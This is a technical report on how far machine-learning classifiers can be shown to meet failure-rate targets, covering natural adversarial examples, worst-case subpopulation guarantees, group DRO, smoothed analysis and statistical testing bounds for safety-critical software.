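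Large-scale training on captioned images has since improved on this. The largest Perception Encoder loses 5.2 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The comparison is imperfect because the older models trained on ImageNet's own photographs and may have learned patterns that help on its standard test. Bolya and colleagues also found gains without adding data. For example, adding a final training stage at higher resolution raised accuracy by 0.5 points on ImageNet and by 1.4 points on average across six tests, including ImageNet. Some of the larger gain would be expected from higher standard accuracy alone, and Taori and colleagues' measure subtracts that part.

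Protection against attacks still carries over poorly to natural adversarial examples. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 vision-language models, including OpenAI's CLIP, which matches images to captions, and versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The attack-resistant versions were right on only 34.2% of ImageNet-A, less often than standard CLIP, although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was comparable. SigLIP2 did best on nearly all the tests. Several of the other tests used edited or computer-generated images, so the ImageNet-A result is more relevant to unmodified inputs.

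### Why random noise implies nearby errors

Random noise and deliberate attacks are more closely related to each other than either is to natural shifts. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains the connection with geometry. An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space. Suppose the classifier is right about a clean image, and a flat boundary at distance d from the image separates it from the region where the classifier is wrong.

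Now add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation σ. The noise therefore carries the image across the boundary with probability

μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

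This formula does not include the number of dimensions, n, but the noise adds up over all of them, so a typical noisy copy lies about σ√n from the clean image. Ford and colleagues give an example using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 3,072 pixel values each. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the clean image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change about 24 times smaller than the typical random one.

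By the same formula, cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million noisy copies, only doubles the distance to the nearest error, to about 0.48. That error is still about 12 times closer than a typical noisy copy. A system could therefore meet a one-in-a-million target under random noise and still fail every time against a capable attacker.

The formula is only approximate for real classifiers, because their boundaries are curved. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers boundaries of every shape. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies are errors, and μ is less than one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This guarantee doesn't cover the clean image, so Ford and colleagues relied on experiments there, and found distances close to those for a flat boundary. In one case, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified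 as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at distance 0.246 from the clean photograph, and a search found one at 0.189. A typical noisy copy was 31.4 from the clean photograph.

Most of these nearby errors may never occur in ordinary use. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied a controlled image problem with nearly unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors tended to lie close to the true border between classes, where people also find the images difficult. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere, but restricting the search to realistic images removed 90% of them. If the same holds for photographs, an attacker who can edit pixels can exploit many more errors than fog or an unusual camera angle could produce.

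Training a classifier against attacks can make it less accurate under some ordinary conditions. Ford and colleagues found that this training made CIFAR-10 classifiers more accurate on images with noise or blur but less accurate on images with simulated fog or low contrast. At the lowest contrast, accuracy was 55.3% with the training and 85.7% without it.

### What a score on selected failures means

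ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that were selected adversarially. If the researchers had filtered with a classifier that had different weaknesses, they would have kept different photographs. The selection depends on the system's weaknesses, as an attacker's choices would, unlike fog or a clinic's decision to forward its doubtful scans.

The score therefore can't serve as a probability of failure in use, which depends on how often such photographs occur among the demands. The 80 dragonfly photographs that survived the selection were about 0.1% of those downloaded, so getting 98% of them wrong adds only about 0.1 percentage points to a classifier's failure rate on the original collection. The score doesn't measure performance on the other 99.9%. The discarded photographs are more useful for estimating a failure rate. Both versions of ResNet-50 were wrong on every crop of about 11%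 of the dragonfly photographs, so their failure rate on the whole collection was at least about 11% if the users' labels were correct. This figure applies only to the mix of photographs that people upload to iNaturalist.

Using a single model to select the images also distorts comparisons over time. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better on ImageNet-A than random guessing, which would be right 0.5% of the time. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. On unfiltered natural shifts, early models lost less accuracy, but later models closed the gap more slowly. The rise from 2% to 93% on ImageNet-A therefore overstates how much better classifiers have become at handling unfamiliar conditions in general.

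Still, such collections can reveal weaknesses that barely affect average accuracy. If photographs of swimming alligators make up 0.1% of the test set, a classifier that fails on all of them loses only 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy. ImageNet-A also showed that classifiers with different designs shared many weaknesses, and it contained enough examples for Li and colleagues to test a possible cause.

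For a safety target, natural adversarial examples are probably most useful for finding hard conditions, such as small objects in cluttered scenes. Engineers can then collect new cases of a condition without selecting them by whether the model fails, measure the model's failure rate on them, and estimate the condition's share of the operational profile. This only covers conditions that someone has thought to name, whereas guarantees for every large enough subpopulation don't require naming them.

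### Hard photographs chosen without a model

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, chose unusual photographs by their content. They used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object, and scored each pair of objects a and b by how often they appear together:

score(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the share of photographs that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The score is zero if the objects appear together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. A toaster and a microwave are a typical pair, and a toaster and a car are an atypical one.

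For each kind of object, Gairola and colleagues compared photographs of it with its most typical companions and photographs of it with its least typical ones. They took the companions from the top and bottom fifths of the scores and left out photographs with both. No model's errors influenced the split, so model-based filtering can't explain a difference in performance.

All the model families tested scored lower when an object appeared with other objects it is not usually seen with, by 5.4 to 11.0 points on their respective accuracy measures. More training data did not reliably help. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, had a gap of 9.5 points, while a similar model trained on about two billion had a gap of 11.0. Larger models had smaller gaps, but did not eliminate them. The photographs may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the objects, so the unusual combinations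 may not account for the whole gap.

Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 artificial scenes to control their contents more closely and to include pairs, such as a toaster and a giraffe, that never appear together in COCO's training photographs. In a check on an early version of the dataset, people found the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects it never accompanies in COCO. For a version of Meta's DINOv3 model trained on COCO, the figures were 98.0% and 67.0%. Since people could recognise the objects, poor image quality is unlikely to explain the model's errors.

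Gairola and colleagues then tried to repair the weakness by pasting objects into training photographs beside things they rarely appear with. For DINOv3, this cut the gap on artificial scenes by 23.0 points, eliminating it, but cut the gap on real photographs only from 5.5 to 3.9 points. The last stage of training used scenes from the same image generator as the artificial test, which may have improved the result on that test. Pasting objects in without regard to what they usually appear with reduced the gap on real photographs to 4.1 points, so choosing unusual pairings added little. A developer who relied on the artificial scenes would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

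## What can be guaranteed for every large enough subpopulation?

An engineer can limit the failure rate even in conditions that nobody has named, as long as the tests included those conditions and they don't become too much more common in use than in testing. A subpopulation is any part of the tested conditions that makes up at least a stated share of them, such as 1%. A guarantee for every subpopulation of that size covers more than random failure, because it allows the mix of inputs to change in the most harmful way. It doesn't cover attackers who can invent new inputs or repeat one bad input without limit.

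### An opponent who can only reweight

The density ratio of a kind of input is how many times more common it is in use than it was in testing. If snowy signs make up 1% of the tests and 34% of the signs in use, their density ratio is 34. Now imagine an opponent who knows where the system fails and picks the operational profile, but can't push any density ratio above 1/a. If P(A) is the share of test inputs that belong to a set A, and Q(A) is the share in use, the opponent must respect

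Q(A) ≤ P(A) / a for every set A

When a = 1, the opponent cannot change anything. As a gets closer to zero, the opponent's power approaches that of an attacker who can present the same fatal input every time.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, describe the same limit in terms of mixtures. They count Q as a subpopulation if

P = bQ + (1 − b)Q′, with b at least a

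where Q′ is the rest of the tested conditions. The two descriptions agree because a part that makes up a share b of the whole can't contain any input at more than 1/b times its overall frequency. Otherwise the part would contain more of that input than the whole does.

The worst-case subpopulation loss is the highest average loss in any such subpopulation. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the average loss is the failure probability. The opponent maximizes the average loss by choosing the share a of inputs with the highest expected loss. The worst-case subpopulation loss is therefore the average loss over those inputs, which is called the conditional value-at-risk in finance.

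Often there is no obvious value for a, so Li and colleagues suggest fixing the highest acceptable loss instead and finding the smallest share a* for which the worst-case subpopulation loss stays within that limit. They call a* a certificate of robustness. If a* is 2%, the system performs acceptably on every subpopulation that makes up at least 2% of the tested conditions. If a* is 60%, the system may perform unacceptably on a subpopulation containing most of those conditions.

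### One in a million for every 1%

The simplest case is a system that either always fails or never fails on a given input. Let p be its overall failure probability. The opponent fills the subpopulation with failing inputs first. If p is at least a, these fill it completely and the failure rate is 1. If p is smaller than a, they make up a fraction p/a of it. This gives the formula in Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), *Boosted CVaR Classification*:

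worst failure rate = the smaller of 1 and p/a

To hold every 1% subpopulation to one failure in a million, p must therefore be at most 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in a hundred million. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million independent demands without a failure, instead of three million. The same factor of 1/a appears in reliability testing when the mix of demands changes.

Here a*, the smallest subpopulation share the guarantee covers, is the failure probability p divided by the acceptable failure rate. If a system fails once in a million demands and the target is also one in a million, a* is 100%, so the guarantee covers only the tested mix. If the system fails once in ten million demands, the guarantee covers every subpopulation that makes up at least 10% of that mix.

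Real shifts can reach this worst case without an opponent. In the earlier example of a system that gets busier in a crisis, nearly all the failures occurred in the hard condition, so the failure probability rose by a factor of about 34, the full density ratio for that condition.

Unfortunately, the worst failure rate in this formula depends only on p and a, so a developer who compares systems by their worst subpopulations will never prefer one with a higher average failure rate. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved a similar result for opponents who face a limit on the overall distance between the old and new distributions. They found that training against such an opponent tends to produce the same classifier as ordinary training. They attributed this partly to the opponent's freedom to pick out individual inputs,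 and recommended restricting the shifts to ones with a realistic structure.

Randomisation can also reduce the worst failure rate for a subpopulation. Zhai and colleagues imagine five models that are each right on 90% of inputs, with at least four of the five right on every input. A system that picks one of the models at random each time still fails on 10% of demands overall, but it fails at most 20% of the time on any input. The worst failure rate for a 10% subpopulation falls from 100% with a single model to 20%. However, the models have to make their mistakes on different inputs, and models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

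### Limiting the opponent to chosen attributes

Li and colleagues let the opponent sort inputs only by chosen attributes Z, such as the weather or a patient's age. They first average the loss over all inputs with the same attributes,

μ(Z) = E[loss | Z]

and then average μ(Z) over the worst share a. Inputs with the same attributes now count as equally bad, so the result can't be higher than when the opponent may single out any input.

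For example, the sign reader from the start of the report misreads 1 sign in 10,000 by day and 1 in 500 at night, and 5% of its test signs come at night.

| Smallest share a | Worst failure rate if the opponent can pick any inputs | Worst failure rate if the opponent can only change the share of night signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 5,100 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 10% | 1 in 510 | 1 in 950 |
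| 5% | 1 in 260 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 1 in 51 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.01% | Every sign | 1 in 500 |

The figure of 1 in 950 matches the delivery fleet that met half its signs at night. Night signs were ten times as common for that fleet as in the tests, which is the largest increase that a share of 10% allows. The right-hand column never gets worse than 1 in 500, because the worst the opponent can do is make every sign a night sign.

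This lower figure depends on the extra assumption that the mix of signs within the day and within the night stays as it was in the tests. If the reader mostly fails on wet signs at night, a rainy winter could push its failure rate above 1 in 500. Adding rain to the attributes would cover this case, but each new attribute gives the opponent more freedom. If the attributes include the whole input and its correct answer, the figures return to those in the left-hand column.

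Errors can also depend on combinations of attributes. Li and colleagues examined models that predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone, so checking each attribute separately would have missed some of the patients with the least accurate predictions.

Leaving the correct answer out of the attributes can make the estimate of worst-case loss more accurate when the data are noisy. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) illustrates this with a simple prediction problem that contains a 15% minority. An opponent who could select on both inputs and answers mostly picked points with large random noise, so the estimate overstated the true worst-case loss. When the opponent could select only on inputs, the estimate was close.

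A developer may also want to hold part of the population fixed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, consider a diagnostic model that moves to a hospital where doctors order different tests for the same kinds of patient. When the opponent could change the whole mix of patients, the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution. The age distribution stayed the same when the opponent could change only the test orders, given each patient's age and history.

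### Estimating the worst-case loss

Testers can't observe μ(Z) directly, because each test gives a single outcome, not an expected loss. Li and colleagues train a second model to predict the loss from the attributes. They apply it to cases it was not trained on, average the worst share of its predictions, and correct that average by the difference between the actual and predicted losses in that share. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, as in ordinary sampling, but their bounds on the error grow in proportion to 1/a.

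In a test of the method on data from 4,788 warfarin patients, all four kinds of model had a much higher loss on the worst 5% than on average, up to six times as high. The smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over is about that size. A simple linear model did about as well as the more complex ones, even on small subpopulations.

Their other experiment tested whether the worst-case loss could help a developer pick a model for future conditions. Four models sorted satellite images into 62 kinds of land use, and each was right on about 60% of images from 2013 or earlier. One of them, a version of CLIP, had by far the lowest worst-case subpopulation loss, although another had the lowest average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% to 53% for the others. On images from Africa, where all the models did worst, it was right 38% of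 the time, compared with 31% to 33% for the others.

The method therefore identified the best model without using any later images. However, four models are a small sample, and CLIP's much larger training set was already a reason to expect it to do better on those images. The loss in this experiment also penalised mistakes more heavily when the model was more confident. If the loss had counted only mistakes and the opponent could pick any inputs, the three models with 61% accuracy would have tied.

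### Smoothed analysis and opponents who adapt

Computer scientists developed a similar compromise to explain why some algorithms work better than their worst case suggests. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear optimisation problems, is fast in practice, but researchers have built inputs that make each common version extremely slow. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis, in which an opponent picks the worst input and random noise then changes it slightly. An algorithm does well in this model if its bad inputs are so isolated that a small random change usually avoids them.

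*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) uses a more general version. At each step, the opponent picks a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of the uniform distribution, and the input is drawn from it. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) notes that results for this kind of opponent also hold when another known distribution replaces the uniform one. If that distribution is the distribution of tested conditions, σ plays the same role as the share a.

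The opponent may also adapt, choosing each distribution after seeing the earlier inputs and the system's responses. For a fixed system with failure probability p, the chance of failure on each demand is still at most p/σ, whatever happened before. The expected number of failures in T demands is therefore at most Tp/σ. If p is one in a hundred million and σ is 1%, a million demands would produce at most one failure on average.

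The limit matters even more for a system that keeps learning. Suppose a system has to learn the cut-off between safe and unsafe values on a scale from 0 to 1. An unrestricted opponent can keep presenting values between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be unsafe, and make the system wrong every time. With a smooth opponent, once the gap between those two values has shrunk to a width w, the next value falls inside it with probability at most w/σ. Similarly, *Online Learning* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2011) shows that a tiny amount of noise in the opponent's choices makes it possible to learn rules that separate inputs with a flat boundary, which no system could learn without the noise.

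Haghtalab and colleagues proved that the number of extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, grows roughly as

√(T × d × ln(1/σ))

where d measures the complexity of the rules the system can learn. This is close to the result for independent draws, but it is far too weak for a one-in-a-million target. Even for simple rules with d = 10, and with σ = 1%, the formula guarantees fewer than one extra mistake per million demands only after about 46 trillion demands, ignoring constants.

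These results also require the density limit to hold at every step, given everything that came before. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) therefore describes smoothed learning as an approximation to independence. Consecutive frames from a car's camera are nearly identical, so they violate the limit badly. For a fixed system, the average failure rate over a period stays within p/a as long as the average mix over that period respects the limit. Whether it does can depend on the period chosen. If snow appears in 1% of the tests and 1% of a year's demands, its density ratio is 1 for the year but 100 on a day when every sign has snow on it.

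### Training for the worst group

Developers can also try to make the worst subpopulation better. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst of several groups that the developer has defined:

minimise over models: the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ

where Lᵢ is the average loss on group i. This protects against any change in the groups' shares, because no mixture of groups can have a higher average loss than the worst group. In practice, the training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses and then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss.

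*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on three tasks with misleading shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird against a land background. In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom are blond men. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

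At first, group DRO helped little. Large neural networks can learn every training example, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with or without group DRO. The researchers then kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping early or penalising large parameters. They also gave small groups extra weight, because models tend to do worse on new examples from groups with few training examples.

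The table shows each method's results under the best settings found for it. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training in which each group supplies the same number of examples.

| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
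| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Equal sampling achieved most of the worst-group gain on the two image tasks but slightly reduced worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI. Even in the best result, the worst group's error rate was about 1 in 12, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether the method would help at error rates of one in a million.

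### Which shifts the training helps with

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. In the main comparison, the methods had no group labels, so those that need groups used the classes instead. The methods consistently helped with misleading shortcuts and rare classes. They helped little when some attribute, such as a demographic group, was rare in the training data, and did slightly worse than ordinary training when an attribute was missing from that data.

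A further experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests why. They kept the features a network had learned in ordinary training and rebalanced only its final classification step. This raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for misleading shortcuts and 11.9 points for rare classes, but it made no difference for rare attributes and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for missing ones. Rebalancing changes only how a network uses the features it has learned, so it can't supply features the network never needed for the training data.

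Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in the worst case, meaning that a smaller share of their positive answers was right. A safety target for missed diagnoses could therefore lead a developer to choose a system with more false alarms, unless a second target limits those.

Some of the reported gains may come from comparing against weak baselines. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) includes a stronger version of ordinary training. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, this version raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.6%, slightly above the 74.7% that Yang and colleagues reported for group DRO. It made almost no difference on MultiNLI, and on NICO++, where some groups have no training images, accuracy fell from 35.0% to 33.3%.

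Developers may not need equal amounts of data from every group either. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of a simplified classifier for many training mixes. An equal mix gave 92.1% accuracy on balanced test data, but a tenth of all the mixes, including some very unequal ones, gave at least about 91.8%. If data from one group is expensive to collect, a developer may therefore lose little accuracy by collecting less of it.

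Protection against changes in the groups' shares doesn't extend to changes within a group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of images inside CelebA's minority group, the worst-group accuracy of one leading method fell by about 35%. Training can allow for some change within groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) tested this on census data with a shift in education levels. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with ordinary training, 56% with group DRO, and 61% with a version that also allowed for uncertainty within each group.

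Someone also has to define the groups. Sometimes they come with the data, as in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), which groups patients by the combination of tests their doctors ordered. Other methods try to find groups automatically, but they may still need group labels. *ProME* (2026) trains without them, but its experiments use them to choose between models and measure the results.

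### Implausible mixes

A guarantee for every subpopulation may protect against mixes that would never occur. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors order a laboratory test more often for sick patients than for healthy ones. When an opponent picked the worst 20% of cases while the patient population stayed fixed, every healthy patient got the test and no sick patient did. A hospital that rejected a model because of this result would be guarding against a policy that no doctor would follow.

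Thams and colleagues instead describe shifts as limited changes in a specific process. For example, the odds that a patient gets the test may rise or fall by up to a stated factor, separately for sick and healthy patients. They search for the worst combination within those limits. This gives a more realistic figure but, unlike the original guarantee, it covers only changes that someone has thought to describe.

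*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) notes that robust training gives up some average performance for better performance on hard cases, and may not beat ordinary training when the actual shift isn't the worst one. That loss may be acceptable for a safety target, but a developer should check that the system could encounter the conditions the training protects against.

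### Rare groups and wrong labels

Small subpopulations are hard to measure. If a condition makes up 1% of randomly chosen tests, running three million tests of it requires 300 million tests in total. Reweighting existing data doesn't solve this. Thams and colleagues point out that estimates become very uncertain when density ratios are large, because a few heavily weighted cases then determine the result.

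Testers can run fewer tests by collecting cases of each condition separately. To show at 95% confidence that all of 20 named conditions meet a one-in-a-million target, they would need about six million failure-free tests of each, or 120 million in total. That is fewer than the 300 million needed for every possible 1% subpopulation, and this approach covers named conditions much rarer than 1%. But it doesn't cover conditions that aren't on the list, or changes within the listed ones.

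Wrong labels are also a problem, because the worst cases in a dataset often include its mistakes. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Training for the worst cases was unstable and less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst-off demographic group. Worst-case training became stable and accurate after they removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training records. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which made worst-case training much worse again and ordinary training only slightly worse.

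Their remedy is to ignore a small fraction of the cases with the highest losses during training. Doing the same when testing against a safety target would be dangerous, because at one failure in a million, the real failures would be among the discarded cases. Testers would have to examine each apparent failure by hand to find out whether the system or the label was wrong.

### Conditions with no test data

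Reweighting can't cover conditions that never appeared in the tests, because multiplying a share of zero still gives zero. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a model tested only on data from an emergency department. Some events in an intensive care unit never occur in an emergency department, so reweighting those data can't show how the model would handle them.

Testers can, however, choose a test mix that differs from an ordinary day, because the density ratio compares use with the tests. If snowy signs make up 1% of the tests, covering a day on which every sign has snow on it requires a share a of 1%, and so a failure probability of one in a hundred million on the test mix. If the testers raise snowy signs to half the tests, the share rises to 50%, and one in two million is enough. That figure would be more difficult to reach on these harder tests, but checking it would take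 far fewer demands. A kind of weather that the testers could neither find nor reproduce would still have a share of zero, and the guarantee would not cover it.

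## Does a tested failure rate hold under a different mix of conditions?

A tested failure rate holds only for the mix of conditions in the tests. If engineers know how much more common each condition could become, they can calculate how far to weaken their claim. The correction can be large for a condition that received few tests. The calculation also requires the tests to be independent, and a small doubt about independence can weaken the claim more than a changed mix does.

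### How many tests a target takes

A system with failure probability q per demand passes N independent tests with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. Testers set this equal to a small number α and solve for q, which gives approximately

q = ln(1/α) / N

If a system's failure probability were higher than q, it would have passed every test with probability less than α, so testers call q an upper bound with confidence 1 − α. Supporting that bound takes about ln(1/α)/q tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so a bound of one in a thousand takes about 4,600 tests, and a bound of one in ten thousand takes about 46,000.

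Engineers can do this for moderate targets. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand demands. If a system like this fails a test, engineers have to correct the software and restart the count from zero.

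### One failure in a billion

By the same arithmetic, testing is impractical for the strictest targets in aviation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

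Fixing bugs during testing does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an experiment in which programmers corrected bugs one at a time. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs tend to show up early, and the rare ones that remain take increasingly long to find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

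Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a period without failures tells someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t + t₀)

A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives an even chance of another thousand. An observer would need to have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of surviving a billion more. An observer who had tested for only a thousand hours could expect an even chance of surviving a million only if they had believed, before testing began, that the system had an even chance of surviving nearly that long.

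A good record with earlier projects does not justify such a strong belief. If all n systems built with a development method have succeeded, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

Littlewood and Strigini note that a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft contains many critical systems. The targets are therefore not absurd, but it is hard to show before the first flight that a system meets them.

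How long it takes to test a system against a failure-rate target depends on how often demands arrive. A flight control program may process ten inputs a second, but some protection systems go for months without a demand. By Butler and Finelli's formula, testing the flight control program to the target would take over a million years. A system that received one demand a month could be tested to the same target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli warn that systems with rare demands usually take longer to process each one, so each test would also take longer.

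Computers have also become much faster since 1993. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives a target of one failure in a billion demands for the protection system of the UK EPR, a newer British reactor design. Supporting this with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free tests. If each test took a tenth of a second, a thousand computers could run them all in about five days.

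With this many tests, other doubts matter more than the number of tests. Littlewood and Strigini point to the test harness, which feeds simulated demands to the software, and the test oracle, which decides whether each response is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the oracle misses an important kind of failure and that, if so, the system fails once in 10,000 demands. This possibility alone adds one in a million to the estimated failure probability, a thousand times the target. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that expensive analyses supporting such claims are "so often wrong".

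Other writers have cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit of about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini deny that they set one and say the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence that a decision requires.

### What the standard takes for granted

IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, recommends this kind of testing. Bishop and Povyakalo list its assumptions for systems with rare demands:

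- The test demands have the same distribution as the demands in use.
- The tests are independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
- The testers have an adequate way to detect any failure.
- There are more than 100 tests.
- The system passes all of them.

Bishop and Povyakalo consider most of these reasonable for a reactor protection system. Operators normally reset it after each shutdown, so the software is in the same initial state at the start of every demand. The right response is also easy to define, because the system should shut the reactor down in every simulated incident.

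The assumption about the distribution is harder to satisfy. Each kind of incident forms a demand class, and the number of tests in each class should be proportional to how often that incident occurs. But some incidents have rarely or never happened, so engineers have to estimate how often they would occur. The mix of incidents may also differ from plant to plant. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

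### A correction for a new mix

Bishop and Povyakalo derived such a conversion for cases where only the shares of the demand classes change. Let nᵢ be the number of tests on class i, fᵢ its unknown failure probability, and wᵢ its share of the demands in use. As before, the failure probability per demand is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ. We want to know how large this sum could be, given that every test passed.

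The probability of passing all the tests is the product of the terms (1 − fᵢ)ⁿⁱ, which is at most

exp(−(n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + … + nₖfₖ))

Testers can't rule out a set of failure probabilities if it gives them at least a chance α of seeing no failures. All such sets satisfy

n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + … + nₖfₖ ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side is a limit shared by all the classes. Raising the failure probability of class i uses up the limit at a rate of nᵢ and raises the overall failure probability at a rate of wᵢ. The worst case therefore occurs when the whole limit is used on the class with the highest wᵢ/nᵢ, which is the one with the fewest tests relative to its use.

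If N is the total number of tests, and vᵢ = nᵢ/N is the share of the tests in class i, the upper bound becomes

S × ln(1/α) / N, where S is the largest value of wᵢ/vᵢ

When the shares in use match the shares in testing, S is 1 and the formula gives the standard result. Otherwise, S is the largest density ratio of any class, which also limits the failure rate in a subpopulation. S does not depend on the confidence level.

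Dividing the number of tests, N, by S gives the effective number of tests for the new mix. If S is 10, 10,000 tests support no stronger claim about the new mix than 1,000 tests drawn from it would.

S weakens what testers can claim, but it does not predict how often the system will fail. The true failure probability may fall if the system perfectly handles the class that became more common. The claim is still weaker because the tests can't rule out that all the remaining weaknesses are in that class.

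### Six tests for the rarest class

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with five demand classes and 3,000 failure-free tests. They suppose that the rarest class's share of demands rises by ten percentage points and the most common class's share falls by the same amount.

| Demand class | Failure-free tests | Share of tests | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2 | 540 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
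| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 720 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50.0% | 40.0% |

With the original mix, the 3,000 tests support a bound of about 0.001 at 95% confidence. In the new mix, class 3 is 51 times as common as in the tests, so S is 51 and the formula gives a bound of 0.051. About 59 tests run on the new mix would support the same bound.

The exact bound is 0.040. The formula gives a slightly higher figure because its exponential approximation is poor for a class with very few tests. Six passed tests can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the system fails on 39% of the demands in class 3, and 39% of 10.2% is 4.0%. The other 2,994 tests don't help because they contain no information about this class.

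The remedy takes only 300 extra tests, all in class 3. That class then has 306 tests, equal to 10.2% of the original 3,000, so the bound stays at about 0.001 if class 3 rises to 10.2% of demands.

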